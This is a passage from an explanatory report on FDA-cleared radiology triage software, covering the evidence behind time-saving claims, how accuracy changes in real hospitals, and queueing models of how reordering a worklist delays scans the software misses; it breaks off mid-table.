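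The summary for Annalise Enterprise gives a "triage turn-around time" of 42.3 seconds, although turnaround time in radiology normally means the wait for the radiologist's report. The maker measured it in-house on 303 X-rays, all of which had one of the findings. It then argued that the figure was equivalent to the predicate's, but that doesn't show that either tool saves time.

Viz.ai compared Viz ICH with usual care, but the average it reported is hard to interpret. Notification under usual care took a mean of 38.2 minutes, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 84.3 minutes. Since no time can be below zero, a spread that large means a few patients waited for hours and pulled up the mean. The typical patient probably waited well under 38 minutes. A median would show how much less, as it does for ContaCT, but Viz.ai gave only the mean for Viz ICH.

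In its 2026 submission for the stroke tool, Harrison.ai also tried to estimate the time saved, using published figures. Its software took 81.6 seconds on average. For the usual wait, the company used ContaCT's 2018 figure of 58.7 minutes, which came from 44 patients. It concluded that the tool could cut the time to notification by "up to ~1 hour or more". ContaCT looks for a different finding on a different kind of scan.

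Harrison.ai, following an earlier summary for Rapid NCCT Stroke, describes the figure as the time until a radiologist opened the scan, but Viz.ai had measured the time until the radiologist told a specialist. Harrison.ai also gives the interval's lower limit as 51.5 minutes, which was ContaCT's median for usual care. The actual lower limit was 46.2 minutes.

According to the same FDA document, doctors in hospitals with a dedicated stroke team interpret the first head CT in less than seven minutes on average. A tool that takes 81.6 seconds could therefore save them less than six minutes on average, even if someone responded to the flag instantly. Harrison.ai acknowledges that savings will vary greatly between institutions, and argues that the tool will help most when nobody suspects a stroke, at night, or in hospitals without a stroke protocol. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but a bench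 test of 277 stored scans cannot show whether it is true.

### What audits of the whole list have found

Triage tools have fuller public summaries than most AI devices because their special controls require accuracy results. Of the 691 AI devices the FDA cleared through 2023, only 166 (24%) had a summary that reported sensitivity. For 323 (47%), the summary did not describe the design of any study. The other 368 included 53 with a prospective study and six with a randomised trial. Three of the 691 devices had a summary that reported patient outcomes.

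Other counts are higher because their criteria are looser. RAPS (2025), a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported that auditors had found clinical performance studies for 505 (56%) of the 903 AI devices the FDA had listed by August 2024. A test on stored scans can count as a clinical performance study, so a device like Viz ICH could be among the 56% even if no one had used it on a patient.

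These two audits examined the public information about each device at clearance. Rawan Abulibdeh of the University of Toronto and colleagues instead searched for trials, regardless of when they took place. As noted earlier, they found tests of patient-centred outcomes for only three of 1,357 devices. According to HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization clinical validation of AI medical devices*, they compiled their device list from the FDA's database and an American College of Radiology catalogue, with a cut-off date of 5 December 2025. They then searched for each device in ClinicalTrials.gov, the US trial register, and in PubMed, an index of medical papers.

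Radiology devices were less likely than those in other specialties to have a registered prospective trial. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports that 3 of the 1,059 radiology devices had one, or about 0.3%. These may not be the same three devices that had outcome evidence. The whole list had 34 devices with such a trial, so the other specialties had 31 among 298 devices, or about 10%. Part of the gap must come from scanners and image-processing programs, which rarely need a trial of their own, but they can't explain all of it unless they make up nearly all the radiology devices.

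Such counts can miss evidence in several ways:

- An audit of FDA summaries cannot find a trial that started after clearance. If a hospital had run a randomised trial of ContaCT in 2022, the summary from 2018 would look exactly the same.
- A search of registers and papers can find later trials, but newer devices have had little time to produce any. A tool cleared in November 2025 had a few weeks before the cut-off date.
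- Products change their names. Viz.ai's 2022 clearance calls its tool "Viz LVO ContaCT", so a search for only one of the names could overlook a trial that used the other.
- Hospitals often compare waiting times before and after they install a tool, without registering a trial. Some trials also appear only in the registers of other countries.
- Because the FDA's list counts authorisations, a good trial of one Aidoc product may leave many entries for related versions without a trial.

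The FDA may also have evidence it does not publish. Abulibdeh's team told AuntMinnie that the lack of public evidence "is not proof the FDA is asleep", but added that doctors cannot read evidence that is kept private.

The count could also overstate the evidence, because a registered trial may never finish and only 12 of the 34 devices had posted results. The researchers wrote that even the three outcome studies had "modest sample sizes and limited geographic diversity", as quoted in The Medical Republic's *AI health tools not actually tested on health outcomes*. The main finding would still hold if the search had missed nine out of every ten devices with outcome evidence, since the true number would then be about 30, or 2% of the list.

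Abulibdeh and colleagues propose that makers run a prospective study of at least 500 patients around the time of clearance, and an outcome trial of at least 2,000 patients at several centres afterwards. They count 73.5% of existing trials as having fewer than 500 patients. For a triage tool, 2,000 might still be far too few, because the flag can help only patients who have the finding. Suppose 30% of patients with bleeding in the brain die, and earlier reading could reduce this to 25%. A trial would need about 1,250 patients with bleeding in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If one head CT in ten shows bleeding, the trial would have to scan about 25,000 people.

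## Why does accuracy change between the test and the hospital?

The share of flags that are correct usually falls when a tool moves from the maker's test to a hospital, because the finding is rarer among the hospital's scans. Sensitivity and specificity can change too, because the hospital's patients and scanners differ from those in the test, or because its radiologists use a different standard to decide who has the disease.

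### One tool at three prevalences

The PPV at any prevalence follows from the 93% sensitivity and 90% specificity that Innolitics lists for Viz ICH:

PPV = (prevalence × sensitivity) ÷ (prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity))

At 10% prevalence, this is 0.093 ÷ (0.093 + 0.090), or 51%.

| Prevalence | True flags per 1,000 scans | False flags per 1,000 scans | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
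| 50% | 465 | 50 | 90% |
| 10% | 93 | 90 | 51% |
| 2% | 19 | 98 | 16% |

A radiologist who reads 50 head CTs in a shift at 10% prevalence gets about nine flags, and four or five are false. At 2% prevalence, there are about six flags, and five are false. The number of false flags hardly changes, but the number of correct ones falls from four or five to about one. In about 39% of shifts at 2% prevalence, no flag would be correct.

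A PPV of 16% can be good enough for sorting a reading list, because a flagged scan is eight times as likely to show bleeding as the average scan, but it is much less acceptable for a tool that alerts a surgeon by phone at night.

Hospital results are consistent with the calculated effect of prevalence on positive predictive value (PPV). *Diagnostic Accuracy and Performance Analysis of a Scanner-Integrated Artificial Intelligence Model* covers 435 head CTs from a trauma department, about 12% of which showed bleeding. Sensitivity and specificity were both at least 90%, but the PPV was 56.7%. Prevalence also varies within a single hospital. In *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool*, a 2025 study, 38.4% of patients with major trauma had bleeding, compared with 9.6% of those with minor trauma. A tool as accurate as Viz ICH would have a PPV of about 85% in the major trauma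 group and about 50% in the minor trauma group.

For rare findings, the PPV depends mostly on specificity. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* (Basar, Seker and colleagues, 2026) tested a chest X-ray tool at four hospitals in Turkey and Bulgaria. Only 2.2% of patients had a pneumothorax visible on the X-ray, but with a specificity of 98%, the PPV was still 48%. For fluid around the lung, the PPV ranged from 14% to 89% between hospitals, prevalence from 4.3% to 32.9%, and specificity from 81% to 95%.

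### Clearer cases in the test set

Some bleeds are large and bright, and others are a thin film along the inside of the skull. Sensitivity is an average over all of them, so it changes with the mix, which is called the spectrum effect. In Viz ICH's test, the software detected 99% of bleeds over 10 millilitres and 84% of the rest. At those rates, its sensitivity would be 94.5% in a test set where 70% of the bleeds were large and 88.5% in a hospital where only 30% were.

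*Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage*, published in February 2026, covers 2,153 emergency head CTs. The software found 97.7% of cases with multiple bleeds but 84% of cases overall. Sensitivity was 80.6% when doctors had ordered the scan because of bleeding and 94.1% when the reason was a suspected blocked artery, so a hospital's referral habits can affect the result. Stroke tools are also less accurate for blockages in smaller vessels. In *A multicenter validation and calibration of automated software package*, a 2025 study, the AUC was 0.944 for all large vessel occlusions and 0.880 for those confined to a smaller branch.

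Accuracy also depends on the mix of scans without the finding, which can make a tool more accurate in a hospital than in the test. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025) covers 29,766 head CTs from 14 hospitals. Viz ICH flagged about 4.9% of these scans. At the accuracy measured in the maker's test, it would have flagged at least 10%, so its specificity must have been higher in these hospitals. Their normal scans may have been more straightforward than those in the test set, or they may have used a newer version of the software.

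### Scans that get no result

When makers test their software, they usually leave out scans it cannot process, but such scans can be common in practice. In the 2023 study *Accuracy of artificial intelligence software for CT angiography in stroke*, the program e-CTA failed to process 18% of the scans and found about three quarters of the blockages in the rest. If it failed to process the same share of scans with a blockage, it would find only about 62% of all blockages.

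Technical failures leave some scans unanalysed. *Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection*, published in January 2026, reports that an overloaded graphics processor stopped a chest X-ray tool for 14 days, during which the hospital took 3,610 X-rays. If a reading list shows only flags, a radiologist cannot tell whether the software classed an unflagged scan as normal or never analysed it.

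### Different scanners and settings

Hospitals use different radiation doses, slice thicknesses and methods of turning raw measurements into an image. In patients, it is hard to separate the effect of these settings from differences in disease. *Inconsistency of AI in intracranial aneurysm detection*, a 2025 study, avoided this problem by scanning an artificial head that contained aneurysms, which are bulges in artery walls. The study produced 126 sets of images of this head with different doses and processing methods. The software flagged 117 of them and returned a negative result for the other nine (7.1%).

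The aneurysms were the same every time, so the misses must have come from the settings or from random noise in the images. The experiment shows that a hospital could change a tool's accuracy just by lowering the radiation dose of its scans, but an artificial head cannot be used to measure how often this happens in patients.

### Sex, age, race and insurance

In 2021, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues reported that chest X-ray classifiers were more likely to miss disease in patients who were female, young, Black, Hispanic or insured by Medicaid, the US public programme for people on low incomes. The software may be worse at telling sick from healthy patients in these groups, or it may tell them apart equally well but give the whole group lower scores, so that fewer sick patients reach the threshold.

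*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) found evidence for the second explanation. The study tested 117 research classifiers on chest X-rays from two US hospitals that record race. Within each hospital, no classifier had a statistically significant difference in AUC between racial groups. But the false positive rate differed significantly in 107 classifiers at one hospital and 54 at the other. At the first hospital, the median gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates was 12 false positives per 100 X-rays without the finding. At the second, it was 6.

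A low false positive rate often came with more missed disease. Among patients under 40 at the first hospital, the median false positive rate was 13% for Hispanic or Latino patients and 28% for White patients, while median sensitivity was 50% and 70%, respectively. A triage tool with the same pattern would fail to prioritize half of the young Hispanic or Latino patients with a finding.

The results for sex were similar. At the first hospital, the false positive rate differed significantly between men and women in 93 classifiers, but the AUC did not differ significantly in any. The AUC did differ between age groups in 64 of the 117 classifiers, and changing the threshold cannot fix that. Most of the differences by insurance were no longer significant once the researchers compared patients of similar age.

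Lotfinia and colleagues suggest that developers check the threshold for each group before they retrain a model. In their experiments, training on racially balanced data did not remove the gap. They did not test separate thresholds, which would also require the software to know each patient's race. They also did not show that the AUC is equal across races. At the first hospital, a difference in AUC typically had to exceed about 0.08 to be significant, so they could have missed a smaller one.

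These were research models, and commercial tools may do better. *Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism* (2026) found that FDA-cleared tools for clots in the lung had broadly consistent performance across age and sex. In *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026) reviewed 545 studies of commercial radiology products and found that only 77 gave both the number of patients and the results for groups defined by sex, age or race.

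A good overall result can hide a poor one in a subgroup. Walston and colleagues calculate the worst case by assuming that every miss falls in the same group:

lowest possible sensitivity = 1 − (1 − overall sensitivity) ÷ group's share of patients

If overall sensitivity is 84% and the test set is 47% female, sensitivity among women could be as low as 66%. For a group that makes up 14% of the patients, it could be zero. These lower limits assume that each group's share of the positive cases equals its share of the test set. Such extreme results are unlikely, but the overall figure does not rule them out.

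### A stricter or looser standard of truth

A tool's measured accuracy also depends on how researchers decide which patients have the disease. *Performance of a deep-learning algorithm for referable thoracic abnormalities on chest radiographs* (2021) covers 5,887 people who had a chest X-ray and a CT at a health check. The software's sensitivity was 69.6% when the researchers counted every relevant abnormality on the CT, and 82.7% when they counted only those that at least one of three radiologists could see on the X-ray.

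The second standard can exclude a lot of disease. In *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* (Ardalı Düzgün, Taşçı and colleagues, 2026), 44.6% of the 3,573 abnormalities that radiologists confirmed on CT were not visible on the paired X-ray. Excluding them is reasonable when comparing software with a radiologist who reads X-rays, but not when estimating how many sick patients the software will flag.

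Hospitals usually compare a tool with the radiologist's report, which may also be wrong. The rib fracture study reviewed 11 cases in which the software had flagged a fracture that the report did not mention, and CT confirmed the fracture in seven. Such errors in the report make a tool look worse than it is. A tool can also look better than it is if radiologists see the flags before they write their reports, as they did in *Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism*. A flag may alert the radiologist to a small clot they would have missed, which adds a true positive.

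### Change over time

Accuracy can drift after a hospital buys new scanners, changes its protocols or starts to treat different patients. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* cites evidence that more than 90% of AI models can get worse with time. *High Time for Pathology AI* traces a 91% figure to a study of 128 combinations of models and datasets from several fields, and warns that it does not predict how many pathology tools will degrade. The figure does not predict how many radiology tools will degrade either.

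A software update can change a tool's accuracy. According to *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm*, published in March 2026, the current version of one tool for detecting bleeds has a lower specificity than the first, because the developers accepted more false alarms in order to miss fewer bleeds. This may be a good trade, but a hospital that tested the first version would no longer know how many flags to expect.

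Hospitals can watch for drift without labelling every scan by hand. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (2025) describes a system that runs several other models alongside a commercial tool and tracks how often they agree with it. A shift in agreement could mean the tool's accuracy has changed, but someone still has to check the scans to find out.

### How to test a tool before switching it on

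The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2026) told the FDA that many practices find AI models do not perform as expected on their own patients. It gave no figures, but said hospitals need to test models locally before use.

A hospital can check the software's accuracy locally by running it on a consecutive series of the hospital's own scans and hiding the flags from its radiologists, so their reports stay independent of the software. The series should include scans from every scanner the hospital plans to use with the software, and the hospital should count the scans that get no result. Radiologists can then review the cases where the software and the report disagree, along with a random sample of those where both were negative.

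The number of unflagged scans that researchers check can affect the accuracy they measure. In *Independent Evaluation of a Commercial AI Software for Incidental Findings*, Guy's and St Thomas', a London hospital trust, tested an Aidoc tool for unexpected lung clots on 5,042 of its own scans. Two radiologists reviewed the roughly 93 scans that the tool had flagged and 107 of the other 4,949. To calculate results for the whole set, the researchers assumed that the remaining unflagged scans showed no clots.

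Checking only a sample of 107 of the 4,949 unflagged scans saves a lot of work but leaves sensitivity very uncertain. Even if all 107 were clear, the 95% confidence interval for the share of unflagged scans with a clot would extend to 3.4%, or about 168 missed clots. At that upper limit, sensitivity would be only 36% even if every flag was correct. Reading the original reports for all 4,949 would narrow the range considerably.

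A hospital can also compare several products at once. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues, 2026) tested three bleed-detection tools on 4,027 consecutive head CTs from a Swedish emergency hospital. If one tool misses a bleed, another may flag it, so fewer misses go unnoticed.

The precision of a sensitivity estimate depends on the number of positive cases, not the total number of scans. The table shows the 95% confidence interval for a tool that finds 90% of positive cases, calculated with the Wilson method, a standard formula for proportions.

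| Positive cases | 95% interval for sensitivity | Scans needed at 10% prevalence | Scans needed at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70–97% | 200 | 1,000 |
| 50 | 79–96% | 500 | 2,500 |
| 100 | 83–94% | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 200 | 85–93% | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| 400 | 87–93% | 4,000 | 20,000 |

Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many cases. The results from Basar and colleagues also have a wider interval where there were fewer cases, with 71% to 97% for 21 cases of pneumothorax compared with 79% to 89% for 197 cases of fluid around the lung.

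A reasonable minimum for measuring sensitivity is about 140 positive cases. *Deep Learning-Based Algorithm for Automatic Detection of Pulmonary Embolism* gives 137 as the number needed for a lower confidence limit of at least 80% if the tool finds 90% of cases. A hospital that does 50 head scans a day, one in ten of which shows bleeding, would collect that many in four weeks. For a finding present in 2% of scans, it would need about 7,000 scans.

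Walston and colleagues calculate that 139 positive cases of each sex would give a margin of error of about five percentage points. Other subgroups would need similar numbers, but few hospitals could collect that many cases for every age group, ethnic group and type of scanner. The March 2026 study *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* included 45,602 women, but 25 of its 29 subgroups had fewer than 300 positive cases, which limited the accuracy of their sensitivity estimates.

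## When does moving a scan up the list save time?

The time a triage tool saves depends on how busy the radiologists are. FDA scientists have used queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, to work out the relationship.

### The wait without a tool

The simplest model by Thompson and colleagues uses three quantities:

- λ, the arrival rate, is the number of scans that join the list per hour.
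- μ, the reading rate, is the number of scans a radiologist can read per hour.
- ρ = λ/μ, the load, is the share of the time that the radiologist is busy.

In the model, one radiologist reads all the scans, and scans with and without the finding take equally long on average. If a flagged scan arrives while the radiologist is reading an unflagged one, the radiologist switches to the flagged scan and finishes the unflagged one later. Scans arrive at random, and some take much longer to read than others, so a list sometimes builds up even when the load is below 1.

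Suppose the radiologist can read 10 scans an hour, or one every six minutes, and 8 arrive. The load is 0.8. On average, ρ/(1 − ρ) = 0.8/0.2 = 4 scans are waiting or being read. Dividing this number by the arrival rate gives the average time from arrival to the end of the reading, which is 4/8 of an hour, or 30 minutes. Six of those minutes are the reading itself, so the scan waits 24 minutes. In general:

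wait without triage = ρ ÷ (μ(1 − ρ)) = 0.8 ÷ (10 × 0.2) = 0.4 hours = 24 minutes

The wait rises steeply as the load approaches 1. With 4 scans arriving an hour, the wait is 0.4 ÷ (10 × 0.6) hours, or 4 minutes. With 8 scans an hour, it is 24 minutes, six times as long.

### The wait with a tool

Now add a tool with a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, and let 10% of scans show the finding. As in the earlier example with these figures, the tool flags 18% of scans, which here is 1.44 an hour. Flagged scans wait only for each other, so the same formula applies with ρ₊, the load from flagged scans alone, which is 1.44/10 = 0.144:

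wait for flagged scans = ρ₊ ÷ (μ(1 − ρ₊)) = 0.144 ÷ (10 × 0.856) hours ≈ 1 minute

Reordering leaves the average wait over all scans at 24 minutes, which gives the wait for unflagged scans:

(24 − 0.18 × 1.0) ÷ 0.82 ≈ 29 minutes

The tool flags nine in ten patients who have the finding. Patients with the finding therefore wait an average of 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 29.0 = 3.8 minutes, about 20 minutes less than without the tool. Those it misses wait 5 minutes longer than they would have without it.

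With 4 arrivals an hour, flagged scans wait 0.5 minutes and unflagged ones 4.8. Patients with the finding wait an average of 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 4.8 = 0.9 minutes, so the tool saves them about 3 minutes. The table gives the same calculation for other arrival rates, with all waits in minutes.

| Scans arriving per hour | Load | Wait without the tool | Wait if flagged | Wait if unflagged | Average saving with the finding |
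|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 4.8 | 3.1 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 9.0 | 0.7 | 10.8 | 7.3 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 24.0 | 1.0 | 29.0 | 20.2 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 54.0 | 1.2 | 65.6 | 46.4 |

As the tool saves more time for the patients it flags, it also causes longer delays for patients whose findings it misses. At 9 scans an hour, those patients wait almost 12 minutes longer than they would without the tool.

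If a second radiologist joined the first when 8 scans were arriving an hour, the average wait would fall from 24 minutes to about 1 for every patient, flagged or not, though at a far higher cost than software. Waits that short leave a triage tool little time to save, so a tool that works well in a short-staffed hospital may have almost no effect in a well-staffed one. The 2024 journal version of the model, *Applying queueing theory to evaluate wait-time-savings of triage algorithms*, also finds that triage tools are most effective in busy, short-staffed settings.

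### How much the assumptions matter

If the radiologist finishes the current scan before turning to a flagged one, the flagged scan waits ρ ÷ (μ(1 − ρ₊)). In the example, this wait is 5.6 minutes, and the average saving falls from 20 minutes to 16.

False flags delay unflagged scans more than flagged ones. If the tool in the example wrongly flagged 24% of scans without the finding, as Aidoc's eleven-finding tool might, flagged scans would still wait only 2 minutes, but unflagged scans would wait almost 34. A patient whom the tool missed would then lose about 10 minutes instead of 5. Most of the harm from a loose threshold falls on these missed patients and on those with emergencies the tool does not look for.

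Thompson and colleagues give an example with slower reading, at 10 minutes a scan. At a load of 0.8, their summary chart shows that a tool with 95% sensitivity and 88% specificity saves about 36 minutes. They write that the saving is "about an hour" for nearly the same settings. That cannot be right, because the average wait without the tool would be only 40 minutes.

Estimates of how much patients benefit when scans are read sooner also rely on stroke research, in which 3.9% of patients had less disability for every 15 minutes earlier that treatment began. Applying this figure to a reading list assumes that each minute saved before a scan is read also makes treatment start a minute earlier.

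### A test on scans for lung clots

*Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (Thompson, Fergus and colleagues, 2025) compares the model with records from the University of Chicago, whose hospital had installed an Aidoc tool that flags clots on CT scans of the lung arteries. The study covers 11,252 scans, 4,694 from before the installation and 6,558 from after. It measures turnaround time, from the end of the scan to the first radiologist's report, for the scans that showed a clot.

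| Period | Mean before | Mean after | Saving (95% interval) | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work hours | 68.9 min | 46.7 min | 22.2 min (5.85 to 38.6) | 29.6 min |
| Nights, weekends and holidays | 44.8 min | 42.0 min | 2.8 min (−11.1 to 16.7) | 2.1 min |

A few very long waits raise these means. The median fell by 13 minutes during work hours, from 35.4 to 22.4 minutes, but rose slightly off-hours, from 24.7 to 26.0 minutes.

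The model attributes the contrast to load. A scan of some kind joined the list every 2.17 minutes in work hours and every 3.19 minutes off-hours, and the average reading took about 6.2 minutes. With three radiologists at work, the load was:

- 6.2 ÷ (3 × 2.17) ≈ 0.95 in work hours
- 6.2 ÷ (3 × 3.19) ≈ 0.65 off-hours

The weak point of this test is the number of available radiologists, which the hospital's timestamps did not show. The department's radiologists estimated that there were usually three or four. The predictions in the table assume three. With four, the load in work hours would be about 0.71, and the predicted saving would be close to zero. With only two radiologists off-hours and slightly fewer scans, the model predicts a saving of nearly an hour. The good match therefore shows that the model can reproduce the hospital's results with a plausible number of staff, which is easier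 than predicting them from a number known in advance.

Because the design is before-and-after, other changes between the two periods could also explain the time saved. The period with the tool began around December 2019, so most of it fell in the Covid-19 pandemic, when both the patients and the workload may have changed. The share of scans with a clot rose from 13.3% to 16.2%, and the share of outpatients fell from 11.1% to 7.1%. Turnaround for scans without a clot would have shown whether the department had become faster in general, but the study includes turnaround only for scans with one. The difference in time saved between work hours and off-hours is also uncertain, at 19.4 minutes with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −2 to 41.

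The study excluded 5,327 of its original 16,579 scans, almost a third, because their turnaround times were negative. Staff had typed in the time each scan ended, and for these scans it was later than the automatically recorded time of the report. Thompson, Fergus and colleagues argue that the exclusions barely affect the comparison because they treated both periods alike. But a late entry is most likely to produce a negative time when the radiologist reads the scan quickly. If the tool led to more quick readings, the exclusions would remove more of them from the second period and make the saving look smaller. A change in how promptly staff entered the times could bias the result in either direction.

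The tool probably delayed unflagged scans very little at this hospital. Scans with a clot made up only 0.3% of everything these radiologists read, and the tool analysed only one type of scan. The model implies that moving so few scans forward delays the others by an average of less than half a minute. The 5-minute delay in the worked example assumes that the tool analyses every scan on the list and flags 18% of them.

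### Why studies of lung clots disagree

Other hospitals have had mixed results with similar tools. *Deep learning-based automated detection of pulmonary embolism on CT pulmonary angiograms* (Schmuelling and colleagues, 2021) reports no significant effect nine months after installation in an emergency department, with a mean saving of 7 minutes. Rothenberg and colleagues saw mean turnaround fall from 52.1 to 44.0 minutes, which was not significant either. Batra and colleagues reported a significant saving of 12.2 minutes at a university hospital in Dallas.

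These three results conflict less than they seem to. The abstract reproduced by Aidoc gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.6 to 26.0 minutes for the Dallas saving, which includes the other two estimates. The choice of measure also matters, because turnaround includes reading time, which a flag does not shorten. *AI reduces report turnaround time for PE-positive CTPA exams* (Yee) reports that reading in Dallas took 26.5 minutes before the tool and 26.3 after it. *Study Shows Mixed Results with AI Software for PE Detection* (Hall, 2023) reports a significant fall in waiting time for positive scans in the Rothenberg study.

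The differences are far larger for incidental clots, which radiologists find by chance on scans ordered for another reason. Topff and colleagues reported that median turnaround fell from 7,772 minutes (more than five days) to 148 minutes, while Savage and colleagues found no significant change. A flag can save days only where scans usually wait for days, as they did in the Topff study. The usual wait may also explain the Savage result, but Thompson, Fergus and colleagues give no workload figures for the other hospitals, so they have not shown that workload accounts for the disagreement.

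The time saved also depends on whether a tool reorders the list or only displays a notification. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* summarises a systematic review of 38 studies by Momin and colleagues, in which tools that reordered the list cut turnaround by 43.7% and notification-only tools cut it by 7.6%. The mean saving was 12.3 minutes for lung clots, 4.3 for bleeding in the brain and 29.7 for chest diseases. Savings were also larger when the finding was common, although prevalence made little difference in the FDA's model at a load of 0.8.

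### Scans that a doctor has already marked as urgent

A doctor who suspects a dangerous condition can order the scan as urgent or "stat" (immediate), which puts it ahead of routine scans. If 2 of the 8 scans an hour in the worked example were urgent, they would wait 0.2 ÷ (10 × 0.8) hours, or 1.5 minutes, which is the most time a flag could save them.

The Dallas hospital sorted its list in this way before it installed the tool. *Artificial Intelligence Reduces Turnaround Time For Interpretation of CT Angiograms* (Batra, Xi and Peshock, 2023) reports an early analysis of 1,751 scans. Mean turnaround was 86 minutes for routine scans before installation and 45 minutes for routine scans that the tool flagged afterwards. The mean wait was 59 minutes for the first group and 13 for the second. Urgent and stat scans showed no significant improvement. The later journal paper found the same pattern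 in regular hours, with shorter waits for routine scans "but not urgent or stat" (quoted in Medical Xpress, 2023). In the early analysis, routine scans that the tool did not flag waited 68 minutes on average, 9 minutes longer than routine scans had before installation. The model predicts a longer wait for these scans, but the increase was not significant.

Flags are therefore most useful when nobody suspected an emergency. AuntMinnie's *ARRS* describes a conference study of 484 emergency patients with serious lung clots, in which turnaround did not change significantly. This may be partly because doctors had probably already asked for quick readings of many of these scans, and because the tool showed a pop-up message instead of moving the scan up the list.

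Urgent orders save less time when doctors use them too often. If 6 of the 8 scans were urgent, each would wait 9 minutes, and flagging the true emergencies among them could again save several minutes.

### Several tools on one list

Hospitals increasingly run more than one triage tool, and each new tool can push back patients whom the others would have helped. Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, extended the FDA's model to cover this. Their main example is a list of brain scans from patients with one of three conditions, or none:

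- a large vessel occlusion (LVO), which one tool flags
- a subdural haemorrhage, a bleed between the brain and the skull, which a second tool flags
- a subarachnoid haemorrhage, which no tool flags

The first two groups wait less, but the third waits longer. With the paper's inputs of a load of 0.8, a reading time of 30 minutes and the average accuracy of FDA-cleared tools, the formulas above give the following waits. Without any tool, every scan waits two hours on average. With both tools, flagged scans wait about 7 minutes, while patients with a subarachnoid haemorrhage wait about 24 minutes longer than they would without the tools. These times are proportional to the reading time, so with six-minute readings the extra wait would be about 5 minutes.

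The example is somewhat artificial, because cleared tools for bleeding are usually designed to detect both kinds of haemorrhage. But they can miss many cases of one kind, as Viz ICH did with subarachnoid bleeds in its small test, and no hospital has a tool for every emergency. Mastrianni and colleagues also found that a less specific subdural tool can help the third group, because it mistakenly flags some of their scans.

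A hospital with several tools has to decide whether to rank their flags by urgency. In what the paper calls a priority protocol, radiologists read all flagged scans in order of arrival, before any unflagged ones. In a hierarchical protocol, they start with scans flagged for the most time-sensitive condition. With the same inputs, putting LVO flags first would cut the wait for those scans from about 7 minutes to 1.4 and raise the wait for scans with a subdural flag to 8.6. Unflagged scans come last under both protocols, so the hierarchy doesn't change their wait.

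Mastrianni and colleagues checked their formulas against simulations, including one with four tools and nine diseases, and the results generally agreed closely. This confirms the mathematics, but they had no hospital data to test whether the predictions hold in practice. Collecting that data would require identifying every condition on the list and recording when each scan arrived and when a radiologist opened it.

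### A limit on how long a scan can wait

A hospital can protect patients whose findings the software misses by moving any scan to the front once it has waited a set time. Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues simulated this in *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence* (2020), using arrival and reporting times from a university hospital in Hamburg. The software ranked X-rays by eight findings, with pneumothorax as the most urgent. The simulation covered about a million X-rays, and the table shows the turnaround for those with a pneumothorax.

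| Order of reading | Mean | Longest |
|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 80.1 min | 890 min |
| By urgency, few false flags | 35.6 min | 1,178 min |
| By urgency, few misses | 36.7 min | 1,293 min |
| By urgency, few false flags, with a waiting limit | 38.5 min | 979 min |
| By urgency, perfect software | 30.3 min | 320 min |

Reordering more than halved the mean wait but made the longest wait almost five hours longer, because a missed pneumothorax could end up at the bottom of the list. A more sensitive threshold did not solve this. It reduced missed cases from 18% to 5% but raised the false positive rate from 5% to 20%, which put more scans ahead of the cases it still missed.

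The waiting limit removed most of the extra delay and added only 3 minutes to the mean. Baltruschat and colleagues conclude that it brings the longest turnaround back to the current standard, although 979 minutes is still 89 minutes longer than 890. The longest of a million simulated turnarounds depends heavily on chance, so the share of patients who wait more than, say, four hours would be a better guide for a hospital. If the limit is too short for the workload, most scans reach it and move to the front, which puts the list back in order of arrival.

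## Do triage tools help patients with bleeding in the brain?

Triage tools flag most bleeds on head CTs, but there is no good evidence that they help patients live longer or recover better. Studies have found that they save little or no time in emergency departments, where doctors usually read head CTs quickly anyway. They save the most time on routine scans of outpatients.

### Why makers chose bleeding

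About half of deaths from intracranial haemorrhage occur within 24 hours (Ginat, 2021, *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist Decreases Scan View Delay*). Early treatment can keep some bleeds from growing, and closing a burst aneurysm can prevent a second bleed.

These treatments help only some patients. Seyam, Weikert and colleagues (2022), in *Utilization of Artificial Intelligence–based Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, note that mortality has not changed for decades because no specific treatment exists. They doubt that detection software alone will reduce deaths, but think that lowering blood pressure sooner could leave survivors less disabled.

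As with lung clots, a flag can help most when nobody suspects an emergency. For example, an elderly outpatient may have had headaches for three weeks and forgotten a minor fall. Such cases are not rare. In *Retrospective analysis and prospective validation of an AI-based software for intracranial haemorrhage detection*, Zia, Fletcher and colleagues (2022) found bleeding on 13% of outpatients' head CTs at a Melbourne trauma centre and 6% of those from the emergency department.

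### Accuracy in five hospitals

Much of the published evidence from hospitals concerns Aidoc's tool. The table includes a study by Voter and colleagues, described in AuntMinnie's *How well can AI software spot intracranial bleeding on head CT?*, and a 2026 study from Geneva, *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage*. The Geneva study also lists the accuracy that Voter and colleagues measured.

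| Study | Scans | Prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
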